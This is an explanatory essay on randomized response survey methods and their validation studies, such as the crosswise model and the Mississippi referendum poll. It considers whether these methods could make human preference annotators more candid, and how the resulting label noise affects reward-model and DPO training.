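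About half played a prediction game. They predicted a die roll in their heads, clicked to roll the die, and reported whether they had been right, so nobody could catch an individual cheat. But honest players should win about 17% of the time (one in six). About 42% claimed the bonus, so roughly 25% of all players must have cheated.

The others had to roll a six to win, and the computer recorded every roll. The researchers did not tell players about the recording, but players could easily guess it. Only about 5% of them cheated.

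Later in the survey, the researchers asked everyone whether they had reported their result honestly. They randomly assigned people to direct questioning, the crosswise model, the unrelated-question design or the forced-response design, and promised that no answer would affect payment. The crosswise version used a parent's birthday. In the unrelated-question version, people thought of an acquaintance and answered the sensitive question if the first digit of that person's house number was between 1 and 5, which is true of about 78% of house numbers. In the forced-response version, they mentally picked one of twelve boxes on the screen, clicked to reveal the instructions in all of them, and followed the one in the box they had picked. An annotation platform could use any of these methods, because people never enter the random outcome into the software.

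With the recorded rolls, Höglinger and Jann could estimate how often cheaters and honest players confessed. The prediction game required an extra step. Players who reported losing had no reason to lie about it, so any cheating estimated among them was a false positive. The researchers assumed that fair winners would falsely confess at the same rate, subtracted those false confessions from the total among players who claimed a win, and attributed the rest to cheaters.

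### Confessions from honest players

In the prediction game, 10% of cheaters confessed when asked directly. The forced-response design did no better, at 9%, and the unrelated-question design reached 15%, which was not a significant improvement. Under the crosswise model, 28% confessed, but the method also counted 10.7% of honest players as cheaters. Direct questioning produced almost no such errors.

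The table applies these rates to 1,000 players, 250 of whom cheated.

| Result per 1,000 players | Direct questioning | Crosswise model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters who confess | 25 | 70 |
| Cheaters who deny it | 225 | 180 |
| Honest players counted as cheaters | 0 | 80 |
| Total errors | 225 | 260 |
| Estimated share of cheaters | 2.5% | 15% |

The crosswise model misclassified slightly more people overall, and more than half of its 15% estimate consisted of honest players. Someone who knew only that the true share was 25% would still have preferred it, because 15% is much closer to 25% than 2.5% is.

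In the game with recorded rolls, about 71% of cheaters confessed when asked directly, and the direct estimate of total cheating was about right. None of the randomized designs increased confessions. The crosswise model counted 11.9% of honest players as cheaters, so it overestimated cheating by about eight percentage points. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheaters confessed when asked directly because the computer could have exposed a lie, and that randomization gave them a safe way to lie. The prediction game is closer to an annotator's situation, because no record can expose an annotator who misreports a preference.

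None of the three randomized designs classified people more accurately than direct questioning in either game. The researchers would have missed this if they had assumed that higher estimates of sensitive behavior are more accurate. Their survey also asked about shoplifting and tax evasion, and all three randomized designs gave significantly higher estimates of both than direct questioning did.

Random answering, which pulls crosswise estimates towards 50%, could explain much of the crosswise result. If 20% of respondents answer at random and the true share is 5%, the estimate becomes

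0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 50% = 14%

Among people without the trait, the false positive rate is half the share who answer at random, so a rate of 10.7% implies that about 21% answered at random. If cheaters were equally likely to answer at random, that alone would have raised their confession rate from 10% to about 19%. The remaining rise to 28% may reflect greater candor, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

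Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion more than carelessness, because the same kind of worker made no such errors on direct questions. They also warn that admitting to cheating for $2 may not be representative of answering questions on other sensitive topics. An annotator who prefers a blunt answer about immigration has broken no rule, so she may need less reassurance than a cheater.

### Votes on an abortion referendum

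The strongest evidence for randomized response concerns a vote, which is closer to a preference between two answers. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a "personhood amendment" that would have declared that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6% voted against it.

In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) telephoned people listed in official records as having voted. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong given support for the Republican candidate for governor, because people there seemed especially likely to hide their votes. In those counties, 65.3% had cast the embarrassing vote, "no".

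The researchers compared direct questioning with randomized response, a list experiment and an endorsement experiment. In the endorsement experiment, everyone rated the governor, but half first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. The researchers took lower ratings in that half as a sign of opposition to the amendment. The table shows how far each method's estimates of the "no" vote were from the official county results, after weighting for differences between respondents and voters. The typical error is the root mean square across counties, which gives extra weight to large errors.

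| Method | Average error | Typical error in a county |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 23.6 points too low | 24.2 points |
| List experiment | 14.9 points too low | 16.8 points |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 points too high | 11.8 points |
| Randomized response | 4.0 points too high | 7.5 points |

A bias of 24 points is far above the level at which the benefit of randomization outweighs its extra noise. When asked directly, 19% of people refused to answer or said they didn't know, compared with 13% who gave no answer under randomized response.

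In the randomized version, respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted "yes". Only someone who tossed tails and had voted "no" was supposed to say "no", so the researchers could estimate the "no" vote by doubling the share of "no" replies. Before weighting, the estimate was about 63%. Among people who reported a vote when asked directly, 40% said they had voted "no".

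This was an odd way to protect "no" voters, because the coin could force a "yes" but never a "no". Anyone who said "no" fully revealed the embarrassing vote. The procedure could still reduce the incentive to lie, because a "yes" no longer showed that the person had voted "yes". By Ljungqvist's reasoning, an observer who knew the true result would have thought there was a 48% chance that someone who said "yes" had voted "no".

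Errors could also have raised the estimate. If everyone had answered at random, half would have said "no" and the formula would have put the "no" vote at 100%. The survey included a practice question about whether people had voted at all. The correct reply was always "yes", but about 8% said "no". If those replies were random, about 16% of people were answering at random, since half of them would have said "yes". Removing the same proportion of random answers from the main question lowers the estimate from 63% to about 56%.

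Rosenfeld and colleagues found another problem when they asked how the practice toss had landed. About 65% of those who answered said heads. After adjusting for people who may have said "heads" without tossing a coin, the researchers estimated a "no" vote of 54.9%. Both adjusted figures are further from the true 65.3% than 63% is, but much closer than the direct answers were. The researchers found no sign that counties with more mistaken "no" replies to the practice question had higher estimates of the "no" vote.

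Randomized response therefore probably did make people more candid in Mississippi, although its near-perfect total may be partly due to errors that canceled out. The setting was also favorable. The researchers looked for counties with a large bias, an interviewer heard each reply, and everyone practiced the procedure first. An annotator who judges answers alone on a screen may have less embarrassment to overcome.

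### Welfare fraud and voter turnout

A Dutch study, *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, tested people who had more to lose. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues interviewed people whom the authorities had caught failing to declare income while on benefits. The interviewers did not know this, and the respondents did not know that the researchers would find out. CASAQ is a questionnaire that respondents complete alone on a computer.

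The study used two randomized methods, the forced-response design with two dice and a card method devised by the statistician Anthony Kuk. In Kuk's method, respondents drew a card from each of two stacks, the first with 80% red cards and the second with 20%. Those who had failed to declare income named the color of their card from the first stack, and everyone else named the color of their card from the second, so nobody had to answer "yes" or "no". The statistics are the same as for Warner's spinner with p = 0.8.

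| Method | Respondents | Admitted undeclared income |
|---|---|---|
| Kuk's cards | 105 | 49% |
| Forced-response dice | 96 | 43% |
| Direct interview | 99 | 25% |
| Computer questionnaire | 47 | 19% |

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues included these results in their meta-analysis but gave a slightly higher figure for the dice, equivalent to 46%. Both randomized methods did significantly better than the direct interview, but the comparison covers only people known to have committed fraud, so it could not reveal false positives.

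The researchers later tried Kuk's cards on members of the general public, with more reassuring results. Among 291 people, the estimated share who had voted for two extreme-right parties was 0%, consistent with those parties' tiny vote. If many people had been naming colors at random, the estimate should have been well above zero. The estimated share with a personal loan was 30%, which matched the credit registry, compared with only 16% under direct questioning. Interviewers ran the procedure in person, so these results may not carry over to unsupervised online work.

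One finding suggests that randomized response may work less well for annotators who fear losing work. Van der Heijden and colleagues compared people still receiving benefits with those who no longer did. They concluded that randomization largely removed bias from wanting to look good but was less successful against fear of repercussions. One would expect the opposite from a method that hides answers only from other people. However, the groups were small and may also have differed in ways other than their fear of losing benefits.

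Voter turnout tests the method in the opposite direction. People like to say that they voted, so more candid answers should lower the estimate. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, found that randomized response raised the estimate in all four of their studies.

| Study | Turnout by direct questioning | Turnout by randomized response |
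|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 72.0% | 111.6% |
| Internet survey of a representative panel | 66.1% | 81.3% |
| Second internet survey of a representative panel | 59.5% | 102.0% |
| Six internet panels of volunteers | 69.9% | 87.1% |

Turnout above 100% is impossible, which means many respondents cannot have followed the instructions. In the telephone survey, a coin toss decided whether people answered the question about voting or a harmless one, such as whether they had older siblings. If everyone had ignored the coin and answered the voting question as they did when asked directly, the formula would have given about 107%, close to the 111.6% it did give. Random answering would have given a much lower figure. Respondents may have been eager to report that they had voted, whichever question the coin selected.

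Poor education does not explain the failure. In the second internet survey, the randomized estimate exceeded the direct one by 51 points among people with college degrees and by 28 points among people who had not finished high school.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their telephone survey worked better because respondents practiced first and had only one question to keep in mind. But the internet survey that produced 102% also used a single question, with some people required to say "no" based on a coin flip, so using a single question is not enough to prevent this kind of error.

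### Diseases that almost nobody has had

Researchers rarely have records about each respondent, but they can check a method by asking about a trait that they know almost nobody has. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) did this with a German online panel in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*. The crosswise method falsely estimated that 8% of people had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When they asked other panel members the same questions directly, none of 548 reported having received an organ and two of 547 reported the disease.

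A further check showed that such errors can cancel out in a group total. The researchers knew from earlier answers which respondents had completed the German university entrance qualification. The crosswise model falsely classified 7% of those who had it as lacking it, but it also missed enough people who did lack it that the total was close to the truth. A developer who checked only how often annotators preferred blunt answers overall could be misled in the same way.

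Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with their German students and Swiss panel members, adding a question about dengue fever. The crosswise estimates ranged from 5.2% to 14.7% and averaged 10.7% across both surveys. List experiments did better, as their average did not differ significantly from zero.

Their search for the cause turned up a problem with the birthday questions. On a calendar, about 19.7% of birthdays fall in the first six days of a month. But when the researchers asked people directly whether their mother's birthday did, about 27% said yes. The crosswise formula depends on the assumed rate, and an error of this size matters a great deal. If nobody has the sensitive trait and 27% answer "yes" to the birthday question, 73% will correctly tick "same". Putting 19.7% into the formula then gives

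(0.73 + 0.197 − 1) / (2 × 0.197 − 1) = 12%

This error could occur even if every respondent followed the instructions and believed their answer about the birthday. When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured rates instead of the theoretical ones, the students' false positive rates no longer differed significantly from zero. The Swiss rates also fell but stayed above zero. In that survey, people who rushed through the instructions had a false positive rate about 13 points higher than those who did not. A developer using the crosswise model should therefore measure how often a separate group of annotators answers yes to each harmless question.

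To distinguish honest answers from random ones, Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, asked residents of Konstanz, Germany, whether they had given blood in the past year, which is admirable but uncommon. Red Cross records suggested a true rate below about 4%. Direct questioning gave 11.1%, so people seemed to exaggerate, but the crosswise model gave 18.1%. If the true rate was 4%, about 30% of the crosswise respondents would have had to answer at random to produce that figure. Even if the direct answers were accurate, about 18% would have had to do so.

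The crosswise estimate was 22% among people who answered online and 4% among those who used a paper form. The paper group was small and differed from the online group, so the form itself may not explain the difference. Still, a procedure that works on paper may not work on an annotation platform.

In later experiments, Walzenbach and Hinz tested whether practice helps and found no improvement among people who had encountered the crosswise model before. Their panel answered surveys only once a year. Annotators would use the method far more often, so they might still learn it better, or they might stop reading the instructions.

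### Finding the random answers

Supporters of the crosswise model reply that researchers can reduce or correct these errors. Meisters and colleagues, among others, have tried detailed instructions with comprehension checks. In separate experiments designed to distinguish candid answers from random ones, they could not completely rule out random answering, but found that it did not substantially influence their estimates.

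*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2026) explains why comprehension checks don't reliably detect random answering. Someone can understand the procedure and still click carelessly on the sensitive question, and a careless person can pass a check by luck. Asking people whether they answered at random is not much better, because a random answerer may answer that question at random too. In studies that asked, between 2% and 19% of people said they had answered at random. Wolter and Diekmann used such responses to correct their Swiss estimates, but the false positive rates barely changed.

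The extended crosswise model splits respondents into two groups and gives them harmless questions with opposite odds, such as a 25% chance of "yes" in one group and 75% in the other. If some people always tick "different" because it seems safer, the estimate comes out too high in one group and too low in the other, so researchers can detect the problem. But random answering pulls both estimates towards 50% by the same amount, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal it.

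Sayed and colleagues therefore add a control question whose correct reply they know for each respondent. It pairs a statement that is certainly true or certainly false with a small number task. The respondent memorizes one of five numbers, then notes whether it appears in a second list. For the control question, the second list contains either all five original numbers or none of them. The researchers therefore know whether the respondent's number appears without knowing which number it is, so they also know whether "same" or "different" is correct.

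Someone who answers at random will get the control question wrong half the time. If 10% of replies are wrong, about 20% of people are probably answering at random. The researcher can then reverse the earlier calculation:

corrected share = (estimated share − half the random share) / (1 − random share)

An estimate of 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is 5%.

Sayed and colleagues applied their method to four surveys of doping among elite athletes and found that the correction could substantially reduce the estimates. In all four, athletes who completed the survey fastest had seemed more likely to dope, which is what random answering would produce. But nobody knows how many of these athletes really doped, and the researchers say that only studies with a known answer can show whether the corrected estimates are right. The method also assumes that people are as careless with the sensitive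 question as with the control, so it would miss someone who answers the control correctly but balks at the doping question.

For preference annotation, control questions have an advantage over ordinary gold questions because they test whether an annotator can follow the procedure without testing her opinions, so she can't fail one for sincerely disagreeing. About half of the annotators who answer at random would pass one control question, but only about 3% would pass five in a row. Measuring the overall rate of random answering does not require anyone to lose work over a wrong answer.

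### A pull towards a tie

In a preference comparison, a false positive is an annotator who prefers the cautious answer but is counted as preferring the blunt one. If the tests of the crosswise model apply here, such errors would make lopsided preferences look closer to evenly split than they are. The table shows the effect if 20% of annotators answer at random and the rest answer honestly. The last two columns give the difference between the two answers' scores that best fits each share in the Bradley–Terry model.

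| True share preferring the blunt answer | Crosswise estimate | True score gap | Estimated score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | No finite gap | 2.20 |
| 5% | 14% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Annotators who avoid giving blunt answers make the cautious answer look more popular than it is, while those who answer at random make it look less popular. The two errors can offset each other, as in the offensive joke example, and make annotators seem more candid than they were.

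Random answering can also hide minority views, even though it makes minorities look larger. An estimate of 10% could mean that all annotators answer carefully and a tenth prefer the blunt answer, or that nobody prefers it and a fifth answer at random. A developer who learned to dismiss small shares as noise would dismiss real minorities too. Random answering also shrinks the measured differences between communities. Suppose 70% of one religious community and 20% of other annotators prefer an answer that affirms faith. If a fifth of each group answers at random, the estimates become 66% and 26%, and the gap falls from 50 points to 40. If random answering is more common in that community, for example because the instructions are in its members' second language, the gap shrinks further.

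A correction based on control questions could restore the right averages but would make them less precise. If 20% answer at random, it takes about 7,250 crosswise answers, up from about 4,570, to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct ones in the immigration example, even if the developer knows the rate of random answering exactly.

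## Whether respondents understand and trust the method

Control questions catch annotators who click without thinking, but they miss an annotator who understands the procedure and still refuses to say she prefers the offensive joke when the dice roll requires it, because she doesn't prefer it. She would have answered a direct question truthfully. If enough people behave this way, randomized response can give a lower estimate of how many people have a sensitive trait than direct questioning does.

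### Fear of being misread

In most of John and colleagues' nine experiments, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questioning, and in four it was also less accurate. Several experiments produced negative estimates. If people with a trait simply answered as though they lacked it, the estimate could fall to zero but not below it, except through sampling error. A clearly negative estimate suggests that people are refusing to give replies that the randomizing device requires.

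With the forced-response dice described earlier, the developer allows for one forced "yes" in every six replies. Suppose everyone who prefers the blunt answer follows the dice, but some of those who prefer the cautious answer say "no" when they roll a forced "yes". The developer then subtracts more forced "yes" replies than it received.

| Cautious annotators who refuse a forced "yes" | Estimate if 30% prefer the blunt answer | Estimate if 5% prefer it |
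|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5% |
| Half | 22% | −6% |
| All | 14% | −16% |

Nobody in this example is hiding a preference for the blunt answer. The error is largest when that preference is rare, because more people can then refuse.

John and colleagues traced the problem to people's concern that others would take an innocent reply for an admission. The effect disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, and even when the researchers merely described it as desirable. Confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation, since the procedure was presumably just as complicated in those cases. People had less reason to resist a forced "yes" because it now made them look good.

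Holbrook and Krosnick's turnout estimate of 102% fits this explanation, because a coin flip could require voters to say "no" and many may have refused. People seem to resist giving whichever reply looks worse, so problems arise when the device can require that reply.

This finding is hard to apply to AI outputs, since annotators may disagree about which preference looks worse. The developer could describe the answers more flatteringly, such as by calling the blunt one "direct", but that would also hint at which answer the company likes.

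John and colleagues also tested a simple change meant to make respondents less afraid that their answers would be misinterpreted. It reduced the problem, particularly when that fear was strong. An annotation platform could address the same fear by labeling a button "I prefer the blunt answer, or the dice told me to choose it". The record would then include the innocent explanation, although a manager could still ignore it.

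### Refusing a required "yes"

Some respondents give the safe-looking answer even when the randomizing device calls for the other one, which survey researchers call self-protective answering. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) describes a study by Edgell and colleagues, who could measure this directly because they had fixed the device's outcomes in advance. When the device required people to say "yes", 25% said "no". In interviews for another study, some respondents admitted to changing forced "yes" answers because they did not want to incriminate themselves falsely.

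Edgell's test works only if someone knows what the device told each person, so an annotation company could not run it without breaking its promise. Researchers who don't know the outcomes have to infer self-protective answering from patterns in the replies. A single share of "yes" replies is not enough, because a low share could mean that few people have the trait or that many are refusing to say "yes".

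One solution, which the extended crosswise model also uses, is to split people into two groups with opposite odds. In the immigration example, Warner's spinner would point to "I prefer the blunt answer" 75% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. If everyone follows the spinner, the shares of "no" replies in the two groups add up to 100%, whatever annotators prefer. People who say "no" regardless of the spinner raise the share in both groups, so the total exceeds 100%.

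Suppose 64% say "no" in the first group and 46% in the second. These add up to 110%, so about 10% of annotators always say "no". Solving for the others gives 27% who follow the spinner and prefer the blunt answer, and 63% who follow it and prefer the cautious one. The 10% who always say "no" could prefer either, so the share who prefer the blunt answer is between 27% and 37%.

This calculation assumes that self-protective people say "no" in both groups. But in the second group the spinner usually points to "I prefer the cautious answer", which makes "no" the more suspicious reply. The students Blume and colleagues studied avoided "no" in that situation. If self-protective annotators switched to "yes" in the second group, the shares would again add up to 100% and the developer wouldn't detect them. The forced-response design avoids this problem if the dice can only force a "yes", because "yes"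 is then the riskier reply whatever the odds.

The alternative is to ask each person several sensitive questions and check whether more people say "no" to all of them than the device can explain. Suppose there are three questions and the device makes replies match the truth five times out of six. Even if nobody had any of the traits, only 58% of people who followed the device would say "no" three times. If 65% of respondents say "no" three times, at least 17% must be saying "no" regardless of the device's instructions.

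To estimate more than a minimum rate of self-protective answering, researchers have to make assumptions about how the traits are related. Sayed and colleagues show that wrongly treating two traits as independent can produce an estimate of 16.4% when the true rate is 20%. Political preferences are rarely independent. An annotator who likes a blunt answer about immigration may well like one about crime too, so a developer would need at least three questions and a more flexible model.

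### Seven percent of athletes

Sayed and colleagues propose a design that avoids both difficulties. They ask whether a person has ever used a drug and whether he has used it in the past year. Anyone who has used it in the past year has also used it at some point in his life, so only three of the four combinations of true answers are possible. The researchers still observe four combinations of randomized replies, which gives them one extra piece of information to estimate self-protective answering. A developer could do the same by asking whether an annotator prefers the blunt answer and whether she strongly prefers it, since anyone who strongly prefers an answer also prefers it.

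Sayed and colleagues applied versions of this model to two Dutch doping surveys, one of 2,269 male gym users and the other of 1,050 elite athletes. The gym users watched the words "yes" and "no" switch rapidly between a circle and a square, clicked to stop the movement, and reported only which shape contained their true answer. The estimated rate of self-protective answering was 6.4% among the gym users and 7.1% among the athletes.

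Both figures have a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rates could be anywhere from about zero to 14%. Yet allowing for self-protective answering raised the estimated share of gym users who had ever taken either of the two kinds of drug in the survey from 9.9% to 14.5%. This correction assumes that people who protected themselves were as likely to have used the drugs as everyone else, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

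The share of false replies is lower than these percentages, because a self-protective person who says "no" is often following the device's instruction anyway. In Sayed and colleagues' example, 10% of people have the trait, 20% always say "no", and the device calls for the true answer five times out of six. Fewer than 5% of all replies are false.

Detecting self-protective answering also takes many people. If 90% of respondents have never used the drug and 5% always say "no", researchers using one pair of questions need about 10,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. With two pairs, they need about 4,000. Odds closer to even would make the problem easier to detect, but would also make the estimate of the trait itself noisier.

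### Lies that follow the rules

All these models are designed to detect people who defy the device, but someone can also lie while appearing to follow it. In the unrelated-question design, an annotator who prefers the blunt answer could answer the question about August truthfully and say "no" whenever the sensitive question comes up. Her replies would follow the same odds as those of an honest annotator who prefers the cautious answer, so no statistical model could tell the two apart. Reiber (2021), in *Enhancing the Applicability of Randomized Response Techniques*, discusses people who answer this way and notes that model-fit tests cannot reveal them.

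Reiber suspects such answers could explain a strange result from an online survey about violence between partners. In *Self-protecting responses in randomized response designs*, Reiber, Bryce and Ulrich (2024) surveyed about 3,000 people in Germany, asking each either whether they had been a victim of violence by their partner or whether they had committed violence against their partner. Everyone had exactly one partner, so the researchers assumed the true rates of the two were the same. They expected more self-protective answers to the question about committing violence, since an admission could have legal consequences.

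The model estimated that self-protective answers were more common on the question about being a victim, with a high proportion among women. Allowing for such answers fit the data better than assuming that everyone followed instructions, but the two groups' results were still inconsistent. If researchers can misjudge which of two questions about violence people will find more threatening, developers could easily misjudge which comparisons between AI outputs will make annotators defensive.

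Walzenbach and Hinz note that researchers proposed the crosswise model as a design that offers people no self-protective strategy. But *The one-sayers model for the Extended Crosswise design* (Cruyff, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) models self-protection in an extended version, so people may still look for a safe reply even when none is obvious.

### Understanding the rules and trusting them

Researchers once expected that people would trust randomized response if they understood it. De Schrijver measured how well 272 people, most of them highly educated, understood the method and how much they trusted it in an online survey about unethical behavior at work. One group used the forced-response design and the other used the unrelated-question design. Respondents rolled two virtual dice in a separate browser window so that the survey software would not appear to record the rolls. Afterwards, they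 rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Forced-response | Unrelated-question |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were clear | 5.36 | 4.72 |
| It was clear when to answer what | 5.33 | 4.54 |
| My answers are secret | 4.83 | 4.81 |
| This seems more like a game than research | 4.13 | 3.97 |
| I do not trust this method | 3.19 | 3.06 |

People found the forced-response design significantly easier to understand than the unrelated-question design, contrary to De Schrijver's expectation. The layout may explain this, because the unrelated-question version showed two questions above a single pair of "yes" and "no" buttons. Trust was the same in both groups. De Schrijver calls it low, but "middling" seems fairer, because people on average agreed that their answers were secret and slightly disagreed that they distrusted the method. However, 57 people had already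 quit during the randomized questions, and they may have been the most suspicious.

In their comments, one participant said he would have preferred real dice, and another thought the survey could have recorded his IP address. Others complained that all three rolls had required them to answer the sensitive question honestly. With a 75% chance each time, this should happen to 42% of people, so a fair device can look rigged to anyone who uses it only a few times. Over ten questions, it would happen to only about 6%, but ten replies about the same preference would also reveal much more about that preference.

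Two earlier studies that De Schrijver cites also found that most people understood the instructions but did not trust the protection. One was an online survey and the other used in-person interviews, so the online format is probably not the only cause of the distrust. In *On the comprehensibility and perceived privacy protection of indirect questioning techniques*, Hoffmann, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2017) measured understanding and perceived protection separately and were surprised to find no correlation between them. A company could therefore train all its annotators to follow the dice correctly and still leave them worried about their manager.

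Hoffmann and colleagues found that people generally considered indirect questions more private than a direct one. Reiber's unpublished online study found no such difference. It compared direct questioning with several randomized designs that used different odds, again about violence between partners. People in every group, including the one that answered directly, rated their privacy at the top of the scale. They already felt anonymous, so adding noise could not make them feel more private. Reiber also mentions the argument that randomized response can make people uneasy by reminding them that privacy is at stake.

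Annotators are less likely than Reiber's participants to feel anonymous, since their employer sees their labels. Randomized response could therefore help them more, but they also have better reasons to doubt it. Before introducing it, a developer could ask annotators whether they think a supervisor can see their individual choices and whether that matters to them. If most say no to either question, there is little fear for the method to reduce.

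### How much noise people want

Reiber's participants gave no sign of noticing the odds. In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy* (2017), Bullek, Garboski and colleagues showed participants the odds on a colored on-screen spinner, which told them to answer truthfully, say "yes" or say "no". They asked 228 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to imagine that Facebook would publish their answers to sensitive questions, such as whether they had recently used drugs. Each person used three versions of the spinner for four questions each, then chose one for a final, highly sensitive question.

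The versions differed in how often respondents had to answer truthfully. Each spinner split the forced replies equally between "yes" and "no", so the formulas for Warner's design give its epsilon and its loss of precision.

| Chance of being told to answer truthfully | Epsilon | Randomized answers needed to replace one honest direct answer, if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 6.3 |
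| 60% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.6 |

People felt more comfortable with the noisier spinners and trusted them more. They clearly distinguished the 80% spinner from the other two, but rated the 60% and 40% spinners almost the same. Moving from 60% to 40% would more than double the number of answers a developer needs, which is a large increase for so small a gain in trust.

In the final choice, however, more than three quarters of people picked the noisiest spinner. They had no reason to choose less noise, since the researchers would have to deal with it. Annotators who could choose their own odds would probably do the same, and the developer would have to pay for many more labels.

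The 80% spinner came second, with more than twice as many choices as the 60% one. Several people who chose it said they didn't like to lie and this spinner was the least likely to make them do so. Some recognized that it protected them less. More noise would not reassure these people and might drive them away. Warner's original design, which never requires a false reply, could suit them better than any forced-response spinner.

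Showing the spinner turn, rather than jump to a result, had no significant effect, so a developer probably cannot increase trust by animating it. The Facebook scenario may also have made people unusually cautious, because they had to imagine their answers being read by friends who knew nothing about the spinner. An annotator's employer would at least know how the labels were produced.

### Explaining the odds

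Computer scientists have also studied how to describe differential privacy, the family of guarantees that includes the local version. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations of the protection could increase disclosure on sensitive questions. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023), a study of 963 people, found that stating the odds helped people understand the protection. But *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) found that most people decide whether to share their data before they hear about the protection.

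To explain the odds of Warner's spinner, researchers might tell annotators that about 75 of every 100 people who prefer the blunt answer will say "yes", and so will about 25 of every 100 who prefer the cautious one. This is easier to understand than an epsilon of 1.1, but it also shows how much a "yes" reveals, which could put off a nervous annotator. Bullek and colleagues' participants recognized weaker protection, so clear explanations may increase trust in a strong device but reduce it in a weak one.

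These experiments measured how people felt about a method or whether they were willing to share their data, but not whether their answers were true. A person can agree to answer a question about drug use and then falsely deny using drugs. The difference matters even more for annotation, because annotators have to label every comparison and can rarely decline to share. They can, however, record the label that looks safe instead of the one they believe. A privacy notice that persuades more health app users to share their data might not affect that choice.

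To measure truthfulness, an experimenter would need to know which answer an annotator prefers. One way would be to create the preference, as Blume and colleagues did with squares and triangles. The experimenter could pay annotators according to a secret rule for judging answers, make one of the choices embarrassing or costly to reveal, and vary only the explanation of the spinner. This would show whether a better explanation changes what people record, though an artificial preference might not feel as personal as a real one.

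### Who runs the device

An annotator can roll dice privately at her own desk, but the company can't tell whether she rolled them. Reiber points out that researchers can't rely on people to randomize physically in front of their screens, and that people may not trust an online tool to do it for them. De Schrijver tried a separate browser window as a compromise, but one participant found it difficult to copy the link.

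Annotators might suspect that a company's software spinner records where it lands on the real question. Trying it a hundred times would show them that it points to each statement about as often as promised, but not whether it records the result. The vendor that manages the annotators could run the spinner and keep the outcomes from the developer, but the vendor often reviews their work. Annotators would have more reason to trust an organization with no say over their pay or future assignments.

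Höglinger and Jann's forced-response design solves much of this problem by using twelve boxes, each containing an instruction. The annotator picks a box only in her head, and she can count the instructions to check the odds. Even so, this version did not get more cheaters to confess than direct questioning did. Being able to verify the protection may be necessary for some people, but it was not enough in that study. The boxes also make it easy to disobey, since a person who dislikes the instruction in her box can quietly use another.

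Simplicity also matters. Reiber suggests that dice or cards may seem more obviously random than a relative's birthday, and that short videos could help explain the procedure online, although she knew of no test of such videos. The effort involved may also discourage people. *Response aggregation to obtain truthful answers to sensitive questions* (2023) reports surveys in the United States and the United Kingdom in which a rival technique required less mental and emotional effort from participants than an advanced form of randomized response. This effort adds up for an annotator who has to repeat the procedure for dozens of comparisons.

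People may understand a design well and still be unwilling to follow it. De Schrijver's participants understood the forced-response design best, but Reiber cites several studies in which it made people reluctant to answer or gave less valid estimates than other randomized designs. A developer would therefore need to test whether annotators follow the instructions, not only whether they understand them, for example with harmless comparisons on which nearly all annotators openly agree. If the estimated share for the unpopular answer were well below zero, annotators would be disobeying the device's instructions even when they had nothing to fear.

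## Training models on randomized preference labels

Even if every annotator followed the rules, with p at 0.75 the developer would have to train on labels about a quarter of which name the answer the annotator liked less, without knowing which ones. Warner's formula is little help when most comparisons have only a few labels. Since 2023, computer scientists have worked out how to correct for the noise during training and how much the noise reduces accuracy. They have not tested whether it makes annotators more candid.

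### What happens if the developer ignores the flip

Papers on this subject use Warner's second version, in which software records the annotator's preference with probability p and reverses it otherwise. In the immigration example, the reversals raise the blunt answer's share of the labels from 30% to 40%. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to these labels as usual, the reward model will still score the cautious answer higher, but by 0.41 instead of 0.85, which understates the strength of that preference by about half.

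| True share preferring the blunt answer | True score gap | Share of labels favoring it | Gap if the developer ignores the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.20 | 47.5% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 27.5% | 0.97 |
| 0% | No finite gap | 25% | 1.10 |

Strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones, so doubling every score would not correct the shrinkage. For a comparison with many labels, the fitted score gap cannot exceed epsilon, which is 1.1 here, even if every annotator prefers the same option.

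The shrinkage carries over to the language model, because under the usual training objective a larger score gap moves the model further from its starting behavior. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) also uses this objective. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the strength of that objective is set to 1, it would end up giving the cautious answer 70% of the time with the correct gap and 60% with the shrunken gap.

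*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real preference data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The main dataset was Anthropic's public collection of 161,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, at an epsilon of 1, which flips about 27% of labels. The average gap is how much higher, on average, the trained model scores the reply people chose than the one they rejected.

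| Training labels | Average gap | Chosen reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Not flipped | 0.393 | 64.8% |
| Flipped, no correction | 0.109 | 60.3% |
| Flipped, with correction | 0.316 | 63.6% |

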